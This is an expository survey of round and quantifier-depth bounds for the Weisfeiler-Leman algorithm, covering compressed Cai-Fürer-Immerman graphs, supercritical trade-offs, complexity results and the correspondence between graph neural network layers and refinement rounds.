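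Colour refinement can take n − 1 rounds to settle on a graph with n vertices, but Kiefer and de Mel proved that for n ≥ 3 no two n-vertex graphs first differ in round n − 1. For n = 2 they can, since an edge and two isolated vertices first differ in round 1. No two n-vertex graphs first differ in round n either. Colour refinement distinguishes two graphs at most one round after the colouring of either one settles, so a first difference in round n would require two long-refinement graphs. In such a graph, all but two vertices have a unique colour after round n − 2. The colours after round n − 1 therefore determine which vertices are adjacent, so two graphs that still agree are isomorphic and no later round can distinguish them.

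So n − 2 rounds always suffice for two graphs, and if C² can distinguish them, a C² sentence of depth n − 1 does so. Krebs and Verbitsky constructed pairs that need n − O(√n) rounds, which is fewer than n by at most a constant times √n. The worst-case depth in C² is therefore n, up to a lower-order term.

### A linear upper bound for 2-WL

2-WL colours n² pairs of vertices, so counting colour classes gives an upper bound of n² − 1 rounds before it stabilises. Kiefer and Schweitzer lowered the bound to order n²/log n in 2016 using a combinatorial game. Lichter, Ponomarenko and Schweitzer lowered it to order n log n in 2019 by translating colourings into matrices. In September 2026, Döring and Neuen proved that 2-WL stabilises after at most 5(n − 1) rounds.

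They give the resulting bound on quantifier depth in C³ as 5(n − 1). That figure is exact for formulas about a pair of vertices in a single graph. For a sentence that compares two graphs, the possible extra round and the two outer quantifiers raise the bound to 5n − 2.

The proof represents each colour c by an n × n matrix M_c, with a 1 in row u and column v if the pair (u,v) has colour c, and a 0 otherwise. Multiplying two of these matrices counts walks of length 2:

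(M_a M_b)(u,v) = the number of vertices w such that (u,w) has colour a and (w,v) has colour b.

These are the numbers that the next round of 2-WL records in the new colour of (u,v).

Let L_i be the *span* of the matrices after round i, the set of all their linear combinations. It consists of the matrices that are constant on each colour class, so its dimension is the number of classes. On the six-cycle, L₀ has dimension 3, with one matrix for the pairs (u,u), one for adjacent pairs and one for the rest. The square of the adjacency matrix has entry 2 for the pairs (u,u), 1 for pairs at distance 2, and 0 for all others. It is not in L₀, because it has different values on pairs at distance 2 and pairs at distance 3, which still share a colour. Round 1 separates these pairs, so L₁ has dimension 4.

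For any graph, the spans have these properties:

- L_i is strictly smaller than L_(i+1) until the colouring is stable.
- The product of any two matrices in L_i lies in L_(i+1).
- Each L_i contains the identity matrix, and the transpose of every matrix in it.

Döring and Neuen then bound the length of any chain of matrix spaces with these properties, whether or not it comes from a graph, using complex matrices and the conjugate transpose. Let Λ(n) be the maximum number of steps in such a chain. A longest chain must end with the space of all n × n matrices, since otherwise adding that space would make the chain longer.

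The matrices in L_i generate an *algebra*, the set of all matrices obtained by repeatedly adding and multiplying them. Let s be the last step at which this algebra does not contain every n × n matrix. The proof separately bounds the number of steps up to s and the number after s.

A classical structure theorem applies up to step s. After a suitable change of basis, the matrices of the algebra have square blocks along the diagonal and zeros everywhere else. Some blocks must be identical, but the entries in the blocks are otherwise free. For the two triangles, the stable algebra has dimension 3. The new basis has one vector that is constant on the whole graph, one that is 1 on the first triangle and −1 on the second, and four whose entries sum to zero on each triangle. In this basis, every matrix of the algebra is diagonal, with diagonal entries a, b, c, c, c, c. Each of these entries is a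 block of size 1, and a, b and c can be chosen freely.

Suppose the different blocks have sizes β₁ ≥ … ≥ β_p. With two blocks, every step of the chain either enlarges what the matrices can do on the first block or adds matrices that vanish there. The changes on the first block form a chain of matrix spaces of size β₁. The matrices that vanish on it give a chain of size β₂, with one spare step because the identity of the second block may appear late. Repeating the argument for all blocks gives

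s ≤ Λ(β₁) + … + Λ(β_p) + p − 1.

After step s the matrices generate everything, but they may not yet span everything. Each further step doubles the length of the available products, so j more steps give all products of up to 2^j factors. By a theorem of Paz, products of at most n²/2 factors span everything, so about 2 log₂ n more steps are enough. This estimate alone is too weak, because if the largest block has size n − 1, the recursion takes 2 log₂ n steps to remove a single dimension. Repeating this n times again gives a bound of order n log n.

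Döring and Neuen therefore prove a better estimate for the case where β₁ is larger than n/2. In a chain of greatest length, L_s then already contains every matrix that acts only on the large block. Vectors in that block can reach at least one new dimension with each further multiplication, and only n − β₁ dimensions are missing. Products of at most 2(n − β₁) factors therefore span all matrices. For a block of size n − 1 this takes two steps, however large n is. The full recursion is

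Λ(n) ≤ Λ(β₁) + … + Λ(β_p) + p − 1 + t,

where t is 2 + ⌈log₂(n − β₁)⌉ if β₁ > n/2, and ⌈2 log₂ n⌉ otherwise. The logarithm of n now appears only when every block has at most half the size, which cannot happen often along the way down. Solving the recursion gives Λ(n) ≤ 5(n − 1).

ChatGPT 5.6 Sol found initial proofs of two of the lemmas, the one that splits a chain between two blocks and the one about products when a block is large. Paz conjectured that products of 2n − 2 factors always suffice in his theorem. If so, the same argument gives 4.5n − 5 rounds.

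### A long grid forces linearly many rounds

In the worst case, 2-WL needs a number of rounds at least linear in n, and so does k-WL for any fixed k. Fürer proved this in 2001 using Cai-Fürer-Immerman graphs whose base graph is a grid with k rows and N columns. *Compressing CFI Graphs and Lower Bounds for the Weisfeiler-Leman Refinements* (Grohe, Lichter and colleagues, 2023) gives a short version of the argument using a cops-and-robber game.

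For k-WL there are k + 1 cops. To win, they place k cops across the grid, separating its left and right parts, and use the remaining cop to help push this barrier towards the robber's end. With only one spare cop, they can advance the barrier by at most a constant number of columns per move. If they try to go faster, they open a gap, and the robber can run through it to whichever side is larger when the barrier closes again. The cops therefore need a number of moves proportional to N.

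Grid vertices have degree at most 4, so each gadget has at most eight vertices in the version of the construction without link vertices. The graphs therefore have n ≤ 8kN vertices, which is proportional to N for fixed k. Duplicator survives as long as the robber does, so every C^(k+1) sentence that distinguishes the twisted graph from the untwisted one has quantifier depth at least proportional to n. For k = 2, this lower bound matches the upper bound of 5(n − 1) up to a constant factor.

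### Upper bounds for longer tuples

For k ≥ 3, *The Iteration Number of the Weisfeiler-Leman Algorithm* gave the first improvement on the trivial bound of nᵏ − 1, a bound of order k·nᵏ⁻¹ log n. Grohe and colleagues replaced the matrices with arrays that have k indices, and had to define a multiplication for these arrays that one round of k-WL can carry out. Döring and Neuen lowered the bound to order nᵏ⁻¹/(k − 2)! + nᵏ⁻². Their proof avoids such arrays by reducing the problem to pairs.

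If we fix the first k − 2 entries of a k-tuple and let the last two vary, the colours of the resulting tuples form a colouring of pairs. This colouring follows the same product rule from round to round as 2-WL, so it can change in at most 5(n − 1) rounds. The order of the fixed entries and repetitions among them do not matter, so we need only consider one such colouring for each set of at most k − 2 vertices.

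Some rounds may change none of these colourings and only separate tuples whose fixed entries differ. Such a separation soon shows in the colours of the fixed entries themselves, with the last entry repeated to fill up the tuple. There are only nᵏ⁻² ways to choose the fixed entries, so this can happen in at most about 3nᵏ⁻² rounds. With C(n,j) for the number of j-element sets of vertices, the total for n > k is at most

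3nᵏ⁻² + 5(n − 1) · ( C(n,1) + … + C(n,k−2) ).

For k = 3 this equals 5n² − 2n. The factor 1/(k − 2)! matters when k grows with n, as it does in Babai's isomorphism test.

### Hardness condensation: fewer variables, almost the same number of rounds

Fürer's linear bound was the best lower bound for every k for fifteen years. Berkholz and Nordström (2018), in *Near-Optimal Lower Bounds on Quantifier Depth and Weisfeiler–Leman Refinement Steps*, proved the first lower bound that grows faster than n, though for relational structures instead of graphs. A relational structure is a set of elements with relations that may link more than two elements at once. A relation that links k elements is called *k-ary*, so the edges of a graph are a binary relation.

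Their structures encode a set of parity constraints, such as x + y + z = 1 (modulo 2), that no assignment of 0s and 1s satisfies all at once. Each variable becomes two elements, one for each value, and each constraint becomes a relation among these elements. In one structure the relation uses the constraint's original right-hand side, and in the other it uses 0. As with the Cai-Fürer-Immerman graphs, an isomorphism between the two structures would give a solution to the constraints.

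The pebble game then becomes a game of questions and answers. Player 1 asks for the values of variables but can keep only k answers at a time. Once Player 1 discards an answer, Player 2 may give a different one if asked again. Player 1 wins when the kept answers violate a constraint. The number of rounds Player 1 needs to win equals the minimum quantifier depth of a distinguishing sentence with k variables, and allowing counting quantifiers does not reduce that depth.

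The starting point is a system due to Immerman in which Player 1 can win by keeping three values at a time, but only slowly. The variables are the vertices of a layered pyramid. The top vertex has value 1, the bottom vertices have value 0, and every vertex above the bottom layer is the sum of the two below it. Player 1 can keep a vertex with value 1 and ask about the two below it. One of them must also have value 1, so Player 1 can follow the 1s down to the bottom and reach a contradiction.

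A limited number of extra pebbles hardly speeds this up. In a pyramid of suitable dimension, the d layers below any vertex form a binary tree, so a 1 at that vertex can be moved down to any of 2ᵈ vertices, and Player 2 can safely answer 0 for up to 2ᵈ − 1 of them. A plain binary tree also has this property, but its height is only logarithmic in its size. The pyramids merge many branches, which makes them taller for their size, and with m variables and k pebbles Player 1 needs roughly m^(1/log k) rounds.

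That is less than Fürer's bound. The gain comes from *hardness condensation*, a technique that Razborov developed for proof complexity, the study of how long proofs must be. The technique replaces every variable with a sum of Δ variables from a much smaller pool, so each pool variable occurs in many sums. Reusing variables carelessly would make the system easier. For example, if the pool is x, y, z and the sums are x + y, y + z and x + z, then the three sums always add up to 0 modulo 2, so any two determine the third.

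Berkholz and Nordström use an expander to choose the sums so that every small collection of them has a pool variable that occurs in only one sum, whereas in the example with x, y and z every pool variable occurs in two. This lets Player 2 keep using the strategy for the original system, because as long as a sum still has a free pool variable, Player 2 can choose that variable's value to give the sum the value the strategy requires. The formal proof needs some care, because a single answer might otherwise complete two sums at once.

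Condensation reduces m variables to about m^(3/Δ). Player 1 now needs Δ pebbles for each value that took one before, but with k pebbles the number of rounds falls by a factor of at most 2k. If Δ is about k/3, a condensed system with n variables takes nearly as many rounds as the original, which has about n^(k/9) variables. The number of rounds is therefore n^Ω(k/log k), where the exponent is at least a constant times k/log k. This bound holds for all sufficiently large k up to n^(1/12), and it also applies to the least quantifier depth of a distinguishing sentence.

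The logarithm in the exponent comes from the pyramids. Fürer's grids take linearly many rounds, but they cannot replace the pyramids. The starting system has to remain slow even when Player 1 has many pebbles, and Weisfeiler-Leman with three times the dimension distinguishes the grids in O(log n) rounds. *The Iteration Number of the Weisfeiler-Leman Algorithm*, by Grohe and colleagues, replaces the pyramids with *layered expanders*, which resemble a long grid as a whole, but any few consecutive columns form an expander. A system built on them takes linearly many rounds for any fixed number of pebbles with which Player 1 can win, and condensation then gives n^Ω(k) rounds.

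Neither result applies to graphs, because each new constraint contains the pool variables of several sums, so the relations must link more elements as k grows. Fürer's linear bound was still the best known for graphs.

### Compressed Cai-Fürer-Immerman graphs

Grohe and colleagues shrank the graphs without adding relations. They start from the grid with k rows and let many of its vertices share one gadget. Vertices that share a gadget must have the same degree and must not be adjacent, and their corresponding neighbours must attach to the gadget in the same way. The number of vertices in the compressed graph then depends on the number of different gadgets, not on the length of the grid.

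Sharing gadgets seems to defeat the purpose of the construction, because the gadgets of non-adjacent base vertices are supposed to act independently. With sharing, a cop that lands on one grid vertex in the game also blocks every other vertex that uses the same gadget. Arbitrary sharing did sharply reduce the number of rounds in early computer experiments, but sharing only between vertices far apart looked more promising.

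In the final construction, each row repeats its gadgets periodically, and the rows have different periods. For example, three rows with periods 6, 10 and 15 use 31 gadgets in total, but the combination of gadgets in a column recurs only after 30 columns, the least common multiple of the periods. With larger periods, the length of the grid can far exceed the number of gadgets.

Periods without common factors would delay the recurrence further, but they create what Grohe and colleagues call a "global dependency" among the gadgets. To avoid this, Grohe and colleagues require every prime power that occurs in one period to occur in at least one other. The periods 6, 10 and 15 meet this condition, because each of the primes 2, 3 and 5 divides two of them. The condition limits the least common multiple of the periods to at most the square root of their product, because each prime power in the least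 common multiple occurs at least twice in the product. For k periods of order n, this bound is of order n^(k/2).

Their theorem has the same exponent. For every fixed k ≥ 2, k-WL needs at least on the order of n^(k/2) rounds to distinguish some pairs of n-vertex graphs. This matches Fürer's linear bound for k = 2 and rises to n^(3/2) for k = 3. The bound is stronger than the earlier ones for structures with k-ary relations, even though the construction uses only edges.

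### Where the bounds still differ

The table gives the best bounds for graphs with n vertices. "At least" means that, for infinitely many n, some graphs need this much, and "at most" applies to all graphs with n > k and n ≥ 3. The last column is for pairs of graphs that C^(k+1) can distinguish.

| Dimension | Rounds until the colouring is stable | Depth of a distinguishing sentence in C^(k+1) |
|---|---|---|
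| k = 1 | At least n − 1, at most n − 1 | At least n − O(√n), at most n − 1 |
| k = 2 | At least order n, at most 5(n − 1) | At least order n, at most 5n − 2 |
| k = 3 | At least order n^(3/2), at most 5n² − 2n | At least order n^(3/2), at most 5n² − 2n + 4 |
| Fixed k ≥ 3 | At least order n^(k/2), at most order nᵏ⁻¹ | At least order n^(k/2), at most order nᵏ⁻¹ |

For k = 2, the upper and lower bounds match up to a constant factor. For k ≥ 3, they differ by a power of n that increases with k. The gap is a factor of √n for k = 3, n for k = 4 and n⁴ for k = 10.

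Lowering the upper bound will take more than refining the present proofs, because Döring and Neuen's argument also covers sequences of colourings that k-WL does not produce, and some of these have on the order of nᵏ⁻¹ steps for fixed k. Grohe and colleagues construct them in *The Iteration Number of the Weisfeiler-Leman Algorithm*. Each colouring is finer than the one before, and all are stable under k-WL. If k-WL started from any of them, it would stop at once, so the construction is not evidence that k-WL itself can take that many rounds. A better upper bound would have to use some property of k-WL that these sequences lack.

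## Using extra variables to save quantifier depth

Raising k can reduce the number of rounds, which the bounds for a fixed k do not take into account. A few more variables reduce the quantifier depth from linear to logarithmic on paths, long grids and every class of graphs of bounded treewidth. On some graphs, even nearly doubling the number of variables leaves a depth greater than the number of vertices.

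### Halving a path

In colour refinement, information about the ends of a path travels one edge per round. On a path with n vertices, the colouring therefore settles after ⌈n/2⌉ − 1 rounds, when this information reaches the middle. With 1,000 vertices that takes 499 rounds, whereas 2-WL needs at most 11.

The difference comes from the third variable, which can stand for a midpoint. In Immerman and Lander's formulas D_d(x,y), "the distance between x and y is at most d", each further quantifier doubles the distance:

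D_(2d)(x,y) = ∃z ( D_d(x,z) ∧ D_d(z,y) ).

D₁ has no quantifiers, so D₁₀₂₄ has depth 10.

The rounds of 2-WL follow the same pattern. After r rounds, the colour of a pair (u,v) determines the distance between u and v if it is at most 2^r. This is because round r combines the distances from u to each vertex w and from w to v, and earlier rounds have already determined these up to 2^(r−1). Ten rounds therefore determine every distance on the 1,000-vertex path. One more round adds how far each vertex is from u and from v, which determines the position of the pair up to reversing the path.

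The saving is just as large when the task is to distinguish two graphs. Take the 1,000-vertex path and a graph made of a 500-vertex path and a separate 500-vertex cycle. Both have two vertices of degree 1 and 998 of degree 2. Colour refinement first distinguishes them in round 251, when the two middle vertices of the shorter path have received information from both of its ends, so the least depth in C² is 252. In C³ the sentence

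∀x ∀y D₁₀₂₄(x,y)

has depth 12, and it is true of the long path but false of the other graph, which is disconnected.

The formulas have small depth but are still long, since D₁₀₂₄ written out in full contains 1,024 copies of D₁. More variables also cannot reduce the depth needed on paths below order log n, because each additional quantifier increases the distances a formula can measure by at most a constant factor.

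### Barriers across a grid

Fürer's graphs, whose base graph is a long grid with h rows, show the same effect in higher dimensions. On these graphs, h-WL needs linearly many rounds, 2h-WL needs O(√n), and (3h − 1)-WL needs O(log n).

The cops-and-robber game explains all three figures. A barrier across the grid takes h cops, and k-WL corresponds to k + 1 cops:

- With h + 1 cops there is a single barrier, which can only creep forward, as in the proof of the linear bound.
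- With 2h + 1 cops there are two barriers and a spare. The barriers leapfrog each other in jumps of √N columns until the robber is between them. The spare cop then helps one barrier creep towards the other, which is at most √N columns away.
- With 3h cops there are three barriers. Two enclose the robber and the third lands halfway between them. Whichever outer barrier the robber is now cut off from can leave, and the enclosed stretch is half as long as before.

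For three rows and 10,000 columns, these strategies give the following numbers of moves:

| Dimension | Cops | Strategy | Moves that are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | Creep outwards from the middle | About 15,000 |
| 6 | 7 | Jump 100 columns at a time, then close the gap | About 600 |
| 8 | 9 | Halve the enclosed stretch | About 42 |

### Logarithmic depth for bounded treewidth

As Grohe and colleagues recall in *The Iteration Number of the Weisfeiler-Leman Algorithm*, k-WL distinguishes any two non-isomorphic graphs of treewidth at most k. This can take linearly many rounds, even for k = 1, since a path has treewidth 1. Grohe and Verbitsky showed that (4k + 3)-WL needs only O(log n) rounds on these graphs, and in 2023 Levet, Rombach and Sieger lowered the dimension to 3k + 4.

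The bags of a tree decomposition serve as the barriers. Pebbles on all the vertices of a bag separate the graph there, so Spoiler can confine a difference to the part between two bags and then split that part with a third. On a grid the parts lie in a row, but a tree branches, so a cut in the middle may leave a piece bordered by three bags. Spoiler then needs a fourth bag to split that piece.

A better order of cuts avoids this. Spoiler first cuts on the route between the two enclosing bags, at the point nearest the middle of the part. If the difference lies in the branch that hangs off this point, only one bag encloses it, and Spoiler can then cut at the middle itself. Spoiler therefore needs at most two cuts to reduce the enclosed part to half its size or less, and never holds more than three bags. Three bags contain at most 3(k + 1) vertices, and (3k + 4)-WL has 3k + 5 pebble pairs, two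 more than the number of vertices.

### A saving for all graphs

Paths, grids and graphs of bounded treewidth all fall apart when a few vertices are removed. Without any such assumption the known saving is much smaller. Grohe and colleagues proved that if a C^(k+1) sentence distinguishes two n-vertex graphs, then so does a counting sentence with ⌈3(k + 1)/2⌉ variables and depth

O( k² · n^(⌊k/2⌋+1) · log n ).

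Their abstract gives ⌈3(k + 1)/2⌉ as the dimension, which would allow one variable more than the theorem does.

The figures match what we get by cutting each (k + 1)-tuple into two halves and treating each half as a single point. This gives about N = n^((k+1)/2) points, and each tuple becomes a pair of points. By the bound known in 2023, 2-WL refines pairs of N points in O(N log N) rounds. Multiplying two matrices indexed by points involves three points at once, which gives the factor 3/2 in the number of variables.

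The theorem improves on the bounds for k-WL itself only when k is at least 5. For k = 3, it gives a bound of order n² log n with six variables, but four variables already guarantee order n². For k = 5, using nine variables lowers the bound from order n⁴ to order n³ log n. For k = 10, the bound falls from order n⁹ with 11 variables to order n⁶ log n with 17.

### Why logarithmic depth allows fast parallel tests

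The rounds must run one after another, but the work within a round can be done almost entirely in parallel. Suppose a circuit stores, for each pair of k-tuples a and b, one bit that is 1 if they have the same colour. After the next round, a and b still have the same colour if they had the same colour before and every list of old colours occurs equally often around a and around b. The circuit checks this by comparing stored bits and counting up to n. This takes a constant number of layers with *threshold gates*, which output 1 if at least a given number of their inputs are 1.

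O(log n) rounds therefore take O(log n) layers, with polynomially many gates for fixed k. Circuits of this kind define the complexity class TC¹. Döring and Neuen credit this result to Grohe and Verbitsky and note that it puts isomorphism of planar graphs in TC¹, along with isomorphism of graphs of treewidth at most t for any fixed t. In both cases, some constant dimension identifies every graph in the class within O(log n) rounds.

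A similar speed-up for all graphs would be a much larger discovery. Berkholz and Nordström cite a 1999 construction by Grohe showing that, for fixed k ≥ 2, testing whether two graphs satisfy the same C^k sentences is complete for polynomial time, so every problem solvable in polynomial time reduces to it. A fast parallel test for C^k equivalence would therefore make all of those problems fast to solve in parallel.

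### Supercritical trade-offs

With n variables, a sentence of quantifier depth n can distinguish any n-vertex graph from every non-isomorphic graph with n vertices. The sentence uses one variable for each vertex and specifies which pairs are adjacent and which are not. In a *supercritical* trade-off, limiting one resource forces the other above its worst case when the first is unlimited. Here, that would mean that limiting the number of variables forces the depth above n. The term goes back to Razborov's work on proof length.

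Berkholz and Nordström's lower bound of n^Ω(k/log k) shows such a trade-off, because it is far above n when k is large. For every constant c > 1, they construct n-element structures on which, for every k between (log n)^c and n^(1/7), k-WL takes a superpolynomial number of rounds, n^Ω((log n)^(c−1)), to stabilize.

Grohe and colleagues proved a stronger lower bound on the depth needed when extra variables are allowed. There are constants k₀, α and ε > 0 such that, for all d ≥ k ≥ k₀ and n ≥ αd⁸k⁶, some pair of n-element structures can be distinguished by a k-variable sentence without counting, but satisfies the same C^d sentences up to depth n^(εk). For fixed k, the bound holds until d reaches about n^(1/8). The logarithmic depth bound for bounded treewidth therefore does not extend to relational structures in general.

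For graphs, the corresponding result is due to de Rezende, Fleming and colleagues (2024), in *Truly Supercritical Trade-offs for Resolution, Cutting Planes, Monotone Circuits, and Weisfeiler–Leman*. Their theorem covers all whole numbers c and k with 1 ≤ c ≤ k − 1. If n is large enough, there are two n-vertex graphs that k-WL distinguishes, but on which (k + c − 1)-WL needs at least

( n / (2^(c+10) · k³) )^(k/(c+1))

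rounds. In logical terms, C^(k+1) distinguishes the graphs, and the same bound applies to the quantifier depth of any distinguishing sentence with up to k + c variables.

With c = 1 there are no extra variables, and the theorem gives the earlier lower bound of order n^(k/2). Each further variable lowers the exponent. For k = 10 the bounds are as follows, with a different pair of graphs in each row:

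| c | Dimension | Variables | Rounds needed, at least of order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 11 | n⁵ |
| 2 | 11 | 12 | n^(10/3) |
| 4 | 13 | 14 | n² |
| 7 | 16 | 17 | n^(5/4) |
| 9 | 18 | 19 | n |

The bound exceeds n in every row but the last, so the trade-off is supercritical up to dimension 2k − 3. Beyond dimension 2k − 2 the theorem gives no bound. With 17 variables, the theorem shows that some pairs of graphs need depth of order n^(5/4), while the saving that works for all graphs shows that order n⁶ log n is always enough. Because of the constants, the formula exceeds n only for very large graphs. For k = 10 and c = 1, n must be above about 77 million.

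The proof again compresses a long base graph, this time a cylinder, which is a grid whose columns close up into cycles. It has k rows and, for a size parameter m, roughly m^k columns. With suitable row periods, the compressed graph has order m^(c+1) vertices for fixed k. The robber can survive for order m^k moves against k + c cops. Since n is of order m^(c+1), that is order n^(k/(c+1)) moves.

Extra cops are dangerous here because they can start a new barrier while the old one still stands, and the shared gadgets let each cop block many vertices at once. De Rezende and colleagues deal with this by crediting the cops with "virtual cordons", barriers that the cops have not fully built, and showing that the robber can survive even against these. The changes in the set of virtual cordons from move to move are easier to follow than the cops' positions.

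### Testing equivalence when k is part of the input

Testing whether two graphs satisfy the same C^k sentences takes time n^O(k). This is polynomial for fixed k, but exponential in n if k is part of the input and may be as large as n.

A bound on quantifier depth could have given an algorithm that uses less memory. Suppose a single polynomial p existed such that, for every k, any two n-vertex graphs that C^k distinguishes differ on a C^k sentence of depth at most p(n). To decide, given k and two n-vertex graphs, whether C^k distinguishes them, it would then be enough to check whether Duplicator can survive p(n) moves of the bijective game with k pebble pairs. A recursive program can do this by trying every pair that Spoiler might pick up, every bijection with which Duplicator might answer, and every vertex that Spoiler might then choose. For each of the at most p(n) moves, it has to store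 only the current position, one bijection and one vertex. The search would take an enormous amount of time but only polynomial memory, so the problem would be in PSPACE.

The lower bounds rule out this approach, because the depth that graphs can require in C^(k+1) grows at least like n^(k/2), so no single polynomial works for every k. The problem could still be in PSPACE, since an algorithm might not need to play through the game move by move. Researchers conjectured that the problem is EXPTIME-complete, which means that every problem solvable in exponential time reduces to it. Such a problem has no polynomial-time algorithm, because some problems in EXPTIME provably need more than polynomial time. OpenAI's October 2026 release includes *The computational complexity of Weisfeiler–Leman refinement*, item 133 in the *OpenAI Math Collection*.

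In 2024 Lichter and colleagues proved that the problem is co-NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as any problem whose "no" answers have short, easily checked proofs. Their argument uses the Cai-Fürer-Immerman graphs and a recent theorem that it is NP-hard to decide whether a cubic graph has treewidth at most k. Given a cubic graph G, one can quickly construct the untwisted and twisted graphs X(G) and X̃(G), which C^(k+1) distinguishes exactly when the treewidth of G is at most k. A fast test for C^(k+1) equivalence would therefore also answer the treewidth question, with "yes" and "no" exchanged.

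The same construction shows that it is NP-hard to decide whether the WL dimension of a given graph is at most k. Seppelt observed this independently. This question is harder to handle than equivalence because it concerns one graph and all the graphs that k-WL might not distinguish from it. Showing that k-WL does not identify G requires finding a graph H that k-WL cannot distinguish from G and showing that G and H are not isomorphic.

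For every fixed k, Lichter and colleagues found a polynomial-time algorithm that works if the vertices of G are coloured and no colour occurs more than five times. When the answer is negative, the algorithm also outputs a suitable H. Without the limit on colours, even the case k = 2 includes the problem of deciding whether a given strongly regular graph is the only one with its number of vertices, degree and numbers of common neighbours. They describe this classical problem in combinatorics as "far beyond our current knowledge".

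## Layers of a graph neural network as refinement rounds

A layer of a message-passing network updates every vertex's vector once, just as a round of colour refinement recolours every vertex once. No network with L layers, whatever its weights, can separate two vertices that share a colour after round L. Conversely, for graphs up to any given size, some network with L layers separates all vertices whose colours differ after round L. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?*, and Morris, Ritzert and colleagues (2018), in *Weisfeiler and Leman Go Neural*, found both results independently, and both papers appeared at conferences in 2019. The converse depends on how the network aggregates, how much each vector can store and which activation function it uses.

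### Equal colours give equal vectors

If two vertices u and v, in the same graph or in different graphs, share a colour after L rounds, then every message-passing GNN with L layers gives them the same vector. The proof is by induction on the number of layers t.

At t = 0, a vertex's vector encodes only its label. The round-0 colour is that label, so vertices with equal colours have equal vectors.

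Suppose the claim holds for t, and let u and v share a colour after round t + 1. Then u and v also share a colour after round t, and their neighbours have the same multiset of round-t colours. We can therefore pair each neighbour of u with a neighbour of v that has the same round-t colour. By assumption, u and v have the same vector after t layers, and so do the two neighbours in each pair. The next layer applies the same aggregation function agg and the same update function comb at every vertex. These functions receive the same inputs at u and v, so u and v have the same vector after t + 1 layers.

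The bound for whole graphs follows. If G and H have equal colour histograms after round L, we can match their vertices one-to-one by colour. The final readout then receives the same multiset of vectors from both graphs and returns the same output.

Morris and colleagues state the result for vertices of a single graph, and Schwarzentruber for vertices of two graphs. The difference is slight, because placing G and H side by side as a single graph changes no colour or vector.

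The proof does not depend on the width of the vectors, the activation function or the values of the weights. The function agg may be a sum, a mean, a maximum, or a weighted average whose weights depend on the vectors. Training only chooses the weights, so it cannot produce a network that exceeds the bound.

### What a layer has to preserve

For the converse, a layer must not merge vertices that a round separates. A function is *injective* if different inputs give different outputs. Xu and colleagues prove that a network with enough layers and with injective agg, comb and readout distinguishes every pair of graphs that colour refinement distinguishes. If the vectors after t layers correspond one-to-one to the round-t colours, an injective layer makes the next vectors correspond one-to-one to the round-(t + 1) colours.

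Two popular ways of aggregating are not injective. In this table, based on the examples of Xu and colleagues, a and b stand for the vectors of neighbours:

| Neighbours of the two vertices | Sum | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| {{a, a}} and {{a, a, a}} | Different | Same | Same |
| {{a, b}} and {{a, b, b}} | Different | Different | Same |
| {{a, b}} and {{a, a, b, b}} | Different | Same | Same |

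If all vertices start with the same vector, a network that takes means or maxima over neighbours gives the same vector to every vertex with a neighbour at every layer, so it cannot distinguish the end of a path from the middle. Xu and colleagues saw this effect on two collections of graphs from Reddit discussions, in which they gave all vertices identical features. Networks that took means scored 50.0% on the two-class collection and 20.0% on the five-class one, which is no better than guessing. Their sum-based network scored 92.4% and 57.5%.

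The sums in the table differ only if the vectors encode the colours suitably. If the colours are the numbers 1, 2 and 3, then {{1, 3}} and {{2, 2}} both sum to 4. A positional code avoids such collisions. If no vertex has more than nine neighbours, the colours can be 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on. A sum of 0.203 can then come only from two neighbours of the first colour and three of the third. Larger neighbourhoods need a larger base.

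A layer also has to keep a vertex's own colour apart from its neighbours' colours. Otherwise a red vertex with one blue neighbour gets the same sum as a blue vertex with one red neighbour. The Graph Isomorphism Network, or GIN, which Xu and colleagues designed to meet all the conditions, therefore gives a vertex's own vector an extra weight ε:

hᵗ⁺¹(v) = MLP( (1 + ε) · hᵗ(v) + Σ_{w ∈ N(v)} hᵗ(w) ).

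If the code uses rational numbers and ε is irrational, different combinations of own colour and neighbours' colours give different totals. MLP stands for multilayer perceptron, an ordinary neural network that alternates linear maps with a non-linear *activation function*. It must turn each total into a new code that the next layer can add up without giving different combinations the same total.

A single linear map followed by ReLU(x) = max(0, x) may fail at this task. For any weight w, ReLU(wx) is either wx for all positive x or 0 for all positive x, so it has the same sum over {{1, 3}} as over {{2, 2}}. An MLP with more layers can approximate any continuous function as closely as one likes. This is enough on graphs of bounded size, because only finitely many colours occur and a small enough error keeps their codes apart. *Graph Learning Should Move Beyond Restrictive Views of Spectral and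 Message-Passing GNNs* (2026) shows that if each neighbour's message in a layer is off by at most δ, the sum over d neighbours is off by at most dδ. It also states that GIN matches refinement layer by layer, with L layers for L rounds.

### Explicit weights for a given graph

Morris and colleagues construct the weights directly, keeping the vectors of different colours linearly independent. A linear map can then replace each vector with an indicator that has a 1 in the position for its colour and 0 elsewhere. Summing these indicators over a vertex's neighbours gives the number of neighbours of each colour.

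The layer then uses the counts as digits in base n, where n is the number of vertices, and compares the resulting number with a series of thresholds. Each comparison gives one coordinate of the new vector, 1 if the number is above the threshold and −1 if not.

On the five-vertex path v1 to v5, the first layer separates the two ends from the three inner vertices. In the second layer, the number for each vertex is its count of inner neighbours plus five times its count of end neighbours. Thresholds of 10, 4 and 1.5 then give these vectors:

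| Vertices | Inner neighbours | End neighbours | Number | New vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v2, v4 | 1 | 1 | 6 | (−1, 1, 1) |
| v3 | 2 | 0 | 2 | (−1, −1, 1) |
| v1, v5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | (−1, −1, −1) |

The three vectors match the three colours after round 2, and they are again linearly independent, so the construction can continue.

This layer ignores the vertex's own vector. Morris and colleagues prove that on unlabelled graphs, refinement that ignores a vertex's old colour produces the same colour classes in every round as refinement that uses it. If the vertices have labels, the construction keeps those labels in extra coordinates.

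The construction requires wide layers, because n linearly independent vectors need at least n coordinates. It uses up to n coordinates on unlabelled graphs and up to 2n on labelled ones. The weights also depend on the graph, and each round takes two layers instead of one if ReLU replaces the threshold function.

### From n numbers per vertex to one

For a graph with 1,000 vertices, the construction needs vectors with about 1,000 coordinates. In practice, vectors typically have a few hundred coordinates whatever the size of the graph, as Bravo, Kozachinskiy and Rojas (2024) note in *On dimensionality of feature vectors in MPNNs*. GIN's MLPs may instead need exponentially many parameters. Aamand, Chen and colleagues (2022) point out in *Exponentially Improving the Complexity of Simulating the Weisfeiler-Lehman Test* that this is because the argument for GIN relies on a general approximation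 theorem.

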